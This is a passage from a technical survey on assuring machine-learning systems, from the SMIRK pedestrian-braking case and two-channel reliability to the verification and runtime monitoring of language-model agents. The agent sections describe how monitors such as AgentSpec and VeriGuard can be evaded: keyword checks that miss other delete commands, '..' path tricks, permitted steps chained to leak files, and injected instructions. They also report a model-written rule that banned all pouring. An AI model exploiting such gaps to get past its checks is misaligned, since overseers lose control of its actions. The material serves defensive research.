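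In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK braked as soon as the rules allowed, but it still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, a woman started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.11 metres per second.

Both runs count as passes because SMIRK is required only to start emergency braking when a collision is imminent, not to prevent the collision. This is reasonable if nothing could have stopped the car in time, but a safety case should then state the distance from which the system can protect a pedestrian. In VIVAS, the simulated driving tests described earlier, a monitor would have recorded both runs as violations of "always no crash".

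The number of scenarios is also small, and the developers chose them for variety, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often SMIRK fails to brake in real encounters. Even if the 25 scenarios and their 25 varied copies were a random sample of real encounters, 50 passes would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 6% of them.

### Which claims depend on the monitor

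| Claim | Evidence from before use | Contribution of the monitor in operation |
|---|---|---|
| SMIRK detects pedestrians | verification images and 25 scenarios | none, since it can only cancel a detection |
| SMIRK does not brake for other objects | tests with simple shapes | rejects unfamiliar objects beyond 10 m |
| The detector is fast enough | longest measured time of 51.6 ms, with 100 ms allowed | none |
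| The car is inside its operating domain | a written description of the domain | no check of light, weather or other traffic |

The monitor runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian. If the detector misses someone, the monitor has no box to examine, so protection against missed pedestrians depends entirely on the tests and the driver. The claim about ghost braking does depend on the monitor, but the evidence for trusting it also comes from tests before use, which used geometric shapes such as pyramids. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that nothing appears in their simulated scenes unless they add it, so the scenes contain very few kinds of non-pedestrian objects. An animal or a road sign might look more like a person to both networks than a pyramid does.

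The last row of the table shows a gap in the argument. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to monitor the key assumptions about the environment throughout operation. One of their examples is a car that measures the light level and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark. None of the components in SMIRK's published architecture does this monitoring.

### Why the detector's main claim has no proof

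Hawkins and colleagues let developers verify a model by testing, formal proof or both. Borg and colleagues chose testing because they considered formal methods too immature for a model as complex as YOLOv5. This reason is now somewhat weaker, because a verifier has since proved limited robustness properties of the much larger VGG16 classifier.

The lack of a specification is a more lasting obstacle, as it is for other camera networks. The main claim is that the detector identifies pedestrians in all valid scenarios, and no formula over pixels can express that. A verifier could prove that the detector still finds the person in one test image when every pixel changes slightly. But as Hawkins and colleagues point out, tolerating pixel changes of up to 0.06 in an image is little evidence of whether the detector works in rain.

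Proofs are more practical for the ordinary code around the networks. Developers could, for example, prove that the software never sends a brake command after the monitor has rejected an object. Such a proof would not show whether the rejection was correct.

### When engineers can multiply two probabilities

When an accident requires both a detector and a monitor to fail, multiplying their failure rates is valid only under certain conditions, which *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains. The work grew out of the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The system's main channel had about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. A much simpler hard-wired channel could also shut the reactor down.

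For two ordinary channels A and B, multiplying is usually wrong, because some situations are difficult for both. If f_A and f_B are their failure rates, the failure rate of the whole system is

f_A × f_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that channels A and B fail in a given kind of situation. The covariance term, Cov, is positive when the two channels tend to be more likely to fail in the same kinds of situation, and engineers seldom know its size.

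The problem becomes simpler if channel B may be *perfect*, meaning that it never has a critical failure, however long it is in use. Let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail, so a failure requires that A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design. Once the two probabilities are known, this fact carries no information about whether A fails on a particular demand, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

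This gives

P(system fails) ≤ f_A × p_B

If A fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and B has a 0.01 probability of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands. Engineers must also allow for causes that defeat both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby suggest adding another 1 in 100,000 for these, which doubles the total.

The value of 0.01 is an assessor's degree of belief and needs strong support. Littlewood and Rushby name a simple design, a formal proof and failure-free tests as suitable evidence. They also mention that runtime verification tools can generate a provably correct monitor from a written property. Symbolic methods and monitoring therefore work well together when the proof is about the monitor, which is usually far simpler than the network it checks.

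### Why a learned monitor does not qualify

SMIRK's developers have seen its monitor wrongly reject thousands of images of pedestrians and fail to distinguish cylinders from people at close range. The monitor's probability of imperfection is therefore 1, and the formula gives f_A × 1, which is the detector's failure rate. The monitor may still help a great deal, but we can't use this argument to show by how much.

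A learned monitor has a measured catch rate instead, and engineers have to treat it as an ordinary channel. Imagine a pedestrian braking system that drives in all weather. Its detector misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, and a learned monitor with its own sensor catches 90% of misses in tests. Simple multiplication predicts 1 failure in 10,000 encounters. But suppose that both have trouble in fog:

| Conditions | Detector's misses per 10,000 encounters | Share the monitor catches | Failures left |
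|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 8 | 50% | 4.0 |
| Clear | 2 | 95% | 0.1 |
| Total | 10 | 59% | 4.1 |

The real failure rate is 4.1 in 10,000, about four times the prediction. The measured 90% catch rate can still be correct. If one encounter in nine takes place in fog and the testers mixed their cases in that proportion, the average catch rate is 50% × 1/9 + 95% × 8/9 = 90%. But 80% of the detector's misses happen in fog. The difference between the real and predicted failure rates, 3.1 in 10,000, is the covariance term.

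SMIRK's two networks have even more in common than this pair. They use the same camera and learned from the same three human figures, and the monitor examines only what the detector has selected. Multiplying their error rates could apply at best to ghost braking, which requires both networks to be wrong. SMIRK misses a pedestrian if either network is wrong, so those errors add up. The detector's 165 misses and the monitor's 2,762 wrong rejections make the total of 2,927.

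*Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the argument to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect", with a failure rate so low that it is practically equivalent to perfection. A monitor that misses one case in ten fails far too often to qualify.

Even a simple monitor that has been proved correct has limits. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 American Airlines flight on which a monitor checked the aircraft's data system for faults and treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible, so as faulty data. But the aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified, and the automatic reset it triggered blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor's program can be perfect, but engineers must measure how reliably the monitored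 property indicates real danger. Similarly, a pedestrian brake monitor that applies a fixed rule to radar distance could have a flawless program and still fail whenever the radar does.

### The standards for road vehicles

Car makers have long used ISO 26262 for hazards caused by malfunctions. A detector that fails to detect a construction worker has not malfunctioned, since it computes the output its weights determine. ISO 21448, *Safety of the Intended Functionality*, covers such hazards. It was a candidate standard when the SMIRK project began, and ISO published it in 2022.

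Under ISO 21448, developers first verify the system in known hazardous scenarios. SMIRK's 38 scenarios are tests of this kind. Developers then look for unknown hazardous scenarios and estimate how likely the system is to meet more. If the remaining risk is too high, they must change the system and repeat these steps. Adding a monitor can be one such change, but developers must then analyse the hazards it introduces, such as its rejection of the construction worker. Borg and colleagues found that ISO 21448 and AMLAS fit together well, because ISO 21448 concerns the whole system and AMLAS concerns the evidence for its learned component.

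ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals specifically with AI systems in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It addresses the risk from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults. It describes properties that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains, but does not cover deep neural networks in detail. The ISO draft of August 2024 has sections on setting metrics and thresholds, deriving safety requirements, choosing architectural measures and managing data. SMIRK's error limits and monitor would both fit under these headings.

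ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which is quicker to publish and more provisional than a full international standard. ISO published the first edition in December 2024 and marked it for revision on 10 February 2026, so developers who build a safety case on it now can expect to update the case.

UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is the main reference for vehicles without a supervising driver, and it centres the evaluation on the safety case. The third edition added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). It was still the latest edition in mid-2026. SMIRK falls outside the standard's scope because it only assists a human driver.

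This difference affects the monitor most. When SMIRK's monitor rejects a detection, the system does nothing and relies on the driver. A driverless vehicle would have nobody to brake for the construction worker, so the same monitor would need a different fallback, such as slowing down until the vehicle has identified the object.

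## Language-model agents: rules verified in advance and enforced at run time

A pedestrian detector has a single task, so engineers know roughly which errors to test for. A *large language model* is a network that continues text and can output any text. In an *agent*, a program uses that text to operate tools such as a command line, an email account or a payment service. The agent works in a loop. The model receives the user's request and proposes an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next action.

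A constraint such as "never delete the user's documents" concerns files, but a language model outputs only text. Whether that text does harm depends on the tools that act on it. As Gopinath notes in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026), a response that is harmless as advice can have consequences when it directly starts a payment or changes a database. Both before and during use, engineers can therefore check the agent's proposed actions, the policy that decides whether to allow them, and the code around the model. Static analysis of the models themselves is still limited to small classifiers and narrow properties of small or simplified transformers.

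### How far proofs reach into language models

Text has no obvious counterpart to a slight change in a pixel, so verifiers work on embeddings of words or sentences. In safeNLP, a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, two classifiers, each with 128 hidden units, take sentence embeddings as input. Such a classifier might recognise that a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. Ladner and colleagues report that 418 properties were proved and 662 refuted.

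These results do not cover the much larger network that produces the embeddings. The region around a known sentence's embedding also contains points that no sentence produces, and a paraphrase may fall outside it. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, in *NLP verification* (2025), call this mismatch the *embedding gap*. Because of it, a counterexample may be an input that nobody can type, and a proof may not cover an important paraphrase.

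Language models are transformers, whose attention layers combine information from different parts of a text. To follow a set of inputs through such a network, some verifiers use *zonotopes*. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) defines a zonotope as all points of the form

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β_q g_q, with every β between −1 and 1

Here c is the centre of the set and each g is a direction in which it extends. Suppose one neuron has the value 1 + 0.2β and another has 2 − 0.2β. Their sum is always 3 because the shared β terms cancel, whereas separate intervals would allow any sum from 2.6 to 3.4.

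*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a version of this method to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, to certify that its choice of next token (a word or part of one) stays the same when the embeddings change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40% of the inputs with a safety factor of 2. A factor of 1.5 raised the share to 54% but produced some wrong certificates. A factor of 2 produced none in tests on 150 inputs to GPT-2 and a smaller model, but the method is not sound without a proof that the factor is always large enough.

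*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) reports that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. The paper therefore analyses GPT-2 one layer at a time, assuming a set of possible inputs for each layer. Joining the results would require showing that every possible output of one layer lies inside the set assumed for the next, but at layer 6, for example, the assumed set is still about five times too small. The model may also not be robust, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

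*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) verifies many instances that earlier methods could not, and its advantage over them grows with network depth. But a proof that the next token stays the same would not show that the token is safe.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) come closer to verifying a safety constraint. They study *guardrail classifiers*, networks that score prompts so that a system can block harmful ones. They verify only the network's last step, which computes a weighted sum z of the final internal values. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels a prompt toxic if z > 0. Kezins and colleagues draw a box around the final internal values of 10,000 toxic prompts and calculate the lowest z in the box.

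An invented classifier computes z = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 from two internal values and catches a toxic prompt when z > 0. If x₁ lies between 0.6 and 1 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.5, the lowest z is 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the classifier catches every point in this box. The proof fails if the box is widened to include a toxic prompt with x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.1. The classifier catches that prompt, since z = 0.2, but the wider box also includes the corner at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.5, where z = −0.2.

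Kezins and colleagues tested boxes on classifiers based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and every box contained such a failing point. They call these points safety holes but cannot convert them back into prompts. The boxes also describe toxicity poorly. A single box for GPT-2 included many harmless prompts, while a single box for Llama contained only 23% of new toxic prompts. The results rule out a guarantee for these boxes, but they do not show that a toxic prompt would get through.

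### AgentSpec: a rule before every tool call

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, check what an agent is about to do, so the size of the model does not matter. Developers write rules, each with a trigger, a condition and an action. In AgentSpec's notation, a rule for an agent that manages files by running Python code could look like this:

```
rule @inspect_deletion
trigger PythonREPL
check is_destructive_cmd
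enforce user_inspection
end
```

Suppose a user asks the agent to free some disk space.

1. The model proposes Python code that runs the command `rm -r reports`, which would delete a folder.
2. AgentSpec intercepts the call before the code runs, because the rule's trigger is `PythonREPL`, the tool that executes Python.
3. It evaluates the condition `is_destructive_cmd`, a short function supplied by the developer. The function searches the code for commands such as `rm` and returns "true".
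4. AgentSpec pauses the agent and asks the user. If the user approves, the code runs. Otherwise the agent ends the task.

A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or prompt the model to reconsider. AgentSpec is therefore an online monitor with several fallbacks.

Wang and colleagues tested it on a code-writing agent with 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. They report a figure of over 90%, which fits these counts if two categories are excluded because the agent's 58 programs in them did not contain the requested flaw. The rules missed 31 of the remaining 364 programs, 22 of them in the category of side-channel vulnerabilities, which can reveal secrets through clues such as running time.

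The researchers then inspected the 333 flagged programs as a user would. They judged 58 harmless and let them run, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary. The experiment provides no evidence about deletion, because the agent refused all 30 instructions to delete sensitive files.

Another agent controlled a robot arm. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard, and with rules it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, a relative drop of about 7%. One rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as safe to get wet. This protects a laptop, but it would also stop the robot from pouring onto a harmless object that the developer forgot to list.

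Evaluating the conditions caused little delay. It took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent, whose runs averaged 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, whose runs averaged 9.82 seconds. These figures exclude the time a user takes to answer or a model takes to reconsider.

The conditions are the weak point because they can miss unsafe code. A function that searches only for `rm` misses `shutil.rmtree` (a Python function that deletes folders) and code that overwrites a file with empty content. Wang and colleagues regard checks on the source code as an initial safeguard and suggest that tracking how data moves through a program would make these checks more accurate.

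OpenAI's o1 model also wrote a set of rules. These caught 87% of the risky code, but some covered only the sensitive files named in the examples. For the robot, the model turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, even for watering a houseplant.

### VeriGuard: proving the policy before it runs

In AgentSpec, nobody proves that the function behind a condition is correct. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, add a proof. The developer starts with a request in ordinary language, such as "the agent may delete files only in the folder /tmp/work". The rest of the process has five steps:

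1. *Write.* A language model writes a policy, which is a Python function that allows or denies an action. It also writes a list of conditions that the policy must satisfy.
2. *Clarify.* A model lists ambiguities in the request for the user to resolve. If no user is available, a model chooses the most plausible reading.
3. *Test.* A model writes test cases and corrects the policy when it fails them.
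4. *Prove.* Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove that the policy satisfies the conditions. If the proof fails, the model receives the error or counterexample and tries again.
5. *Enforce.* Before each action, a language model extracts the facts the policy needs from the agent's text, and the policy decides.

The conditions form a contract, which computer scientists write as

{precondition} policy {postcondition}

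If the precondition holds when the policy starts, the policy must finish with the postcondition true. An invented policy for the file agent shows what the proof adds to the tests:

```
def policy(action, path):
    if action == "delete" and not path.startswith("/tmp/work"):
        return False
    return True
```

The postcondition is that the policy allows a deletion only if the path begins with "/tmp/work/". Tests with /tmp/work/draft.txt and /home/ana/thesis.txt would both pass. But the policy also allows the agent to delete /tmp/workshop/plan.txt, which is in a different folder. A verifier that can reason about text would find this kind of counterexample, and adding the missing slash fixes the policy.

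The repaired policy satisfies the contract for every possible path, including /tmp/work/../../home/ana/thesis.txt. In a file path, ".." means "go up one folder", so this path leads to Ana's thesis. The proof is valid, but the contract does not express what the developer meant by "in the folder".

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks designed to make agents misuse their tools, for example by hiding instructions in the text an agent reads. They compared it with a simpler defence that asks a language model directly whether an action complies with the policy. Both defences reduced successful attacks to zero with all four models, so the table shows how many of the original tasks the agents still completed.

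| Model | Successful attacks without a defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack, direct check | Tasks completed under attack, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 61.7% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 76.5% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 70.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 99.8% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

With three of the four models, the agents completed 9 to 15 percentage points fewer tasks than they did without an attack. The response to an alarm strongly affects both how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending the whole task stopped every attack but left every task unfinished. Blocking only the suspicious tool call let the agent complete 44.6% of tasks. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan raised this to 62.1%, but 11.9% of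 attacks then succeeded. Combining the request for a new plan with the block on the tool call gave the best results.

The benchmark does not show how much the proof contributes. When Miculicich and colleagues added the steps one at a time, the generated policy alone reduced successful attacks to about 10%, and clarification and testing eliminated the rest before they added Nagini. A proof would help with cases the tests don't cover, such as the path to /tmp/workshop.

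In a test of access to patient records, VeriGuard made no errors, while hard-coded rules were right 81% of the time. On a set of web tasks with GPT-4o, it caught 99% of the forbidden actions, but about 9% of its refusals were wrong. Miculicich and colleagues don't report the delay, which is probably much longer than AgentSpec's few milliseconds because VeriGuard calls a language model to extract the facts before each decision.

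### From text to facts

A proved policy can still allow a harmful action if the language model extracts the wrong information from a command. Suppose the agent switches to the folder /home/ana and runs `rm -r work`. If the language model extracts the path as /tmp/work/, the policy correctly allows the agent to delete that folder, but the command deletes /home/ana/work and Ana loses her files. The brake controller's monitor failed in the same way when a faulty sensor reported the wrong gap.

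Developers can avoid some of these errors by taking the facts from the tool call itself. In the file example, ordinary code could use the operating system to resolve the path, including any "..", and find which folder the command would affect. Miculicich and colleagues use a language model because agent data is often unstructured and fixed code would be less flexible. That is a good reason when the policy depends on the meaning of an email, but it is weak when the tool already receives an exact path.

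### Who checks the contract?

A wrong contract is harder to detect than a wrong path. In VeriGuard, language models write both the policy and the contract from the same request, so both can contain the same misinterpretation of it, and the proof will still succeed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that automatic translations of ordinary language into formal rules usually have the right syntax but often the wrong meaning, which can give false assurance.

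*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that the quality of LLM-generated specifications remains largely unexamined. When a proof fails, it is often unclear whether the specification is wrong or the prover is too weak.

Miculicich and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on a person confirming that the contract matches the request. Checking the contract is more realistic than checking the language model, because the contract for a file agent may be only a few lines long. The reviewer still has to think of cases like ".." in a file path, so it helps to test the contract on concrete actions that the user would clearly allow or forbid.

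### Permitted steps that do damage together

Checking each action separately can miss harm caused by a sequence of actions. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send emails. If it reads the file and then emails the contents to a stranger, neither action breaks a rule on its own.

A temporal rule can cover this case: "after the agent has read a confidential file, it must not send anything outside the company without approval". The monitor only needs to store whether the agent has read such a file. AgentSpec can support rules like this because its conditions may refer to the agent's earlier steps. But the developer has to anticipate the sequence, and the monitor cannot detect whether a later email paraphrases the file, so it must stop every outgoing message, including harmless ones.

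*Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes runtime monitoring as the most mature approach for agents and the only one with demonstrated use in production, although the guarantees from monitoring cover only one step or a short sequence. The survey also highlights a *verifier tax*, found in a study of agents that carry out transactions, where intercepting most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. For example, if an agent cancels a customer's flight and a monitor then blocks the new booking, the customer has no flight. A monitor for such tasks should therefore check the whole plan before the first step that is hard to reverse, or provide a way to undo that step.

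### Two proposals from late 2026

In October 2026, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues proposed the Foundation Model Assurance Stack in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. It applies to vehicles, drones and robots that use foundation models, which include language models. In their design, the foundation model helps build an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and rules that conventional programs can process, but does not control the machine directly.

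Each interface has a contract, which might require a perception component to report its uncertainty about a pedestrian and to output "unknown" outside the conditions it was designed for. Tests supply failure cases and alarm thresholds, and verification supplies monitors and constraints. A Simplex architecture uses all of these at run time, with a verified controller as the fallback.

Under the proposal, tests, proofs and monitors would all use the same description. But if the model leaves a pedestrian out of the description, a proof about the planner won't protect that person. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions can make the description wrong, and they present the stack as a research agenda.

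In November 2026, Gopinath proposed distributed proof checking at run time, in which a system of several agents may take a joint step only if the step satisfies the rules of each agent and of the whole group. Suppose one agent makes backups and another deletes files. Each votes only for changes that obey its own rules. A shared *logical clock*, which counts agreed steps instead of seconds, advances only if both agents agree and the joint rule holds. The joint rule might be that every file must have a backup before its deletion. Such a group can itself be a member of a larger group.

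Gopinath used the proof assistant Lean to check a theorem that the whole hierarchy satisfies its top-level specification if every agent keeps to its rules and every clock checks its members correctly. Developers could therefore verify each group separately instead of examining every combination of agents.

The specification can also require useful behaviour:

required behaviours ⊆ possible behaviours ⊆ permitted behaviours

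An agent that refuses every request satisfies the right-hand condition but fails the left-hand one if the developer requires it to complete any task. Lean's check of the theorem does not establish the left-hand condition for a particular application, so developers still have to show that the agents can carry out each required behaviour.

The proposed system would run communicating copies of Lean alongside the agents. Nobody has yet proved that such an implementation, including its effects on the outside world, would match the mathematical model. For the file agents, this would mean proving that a recorded backup really exists and that the delete command removes only the file both agents agreed on.
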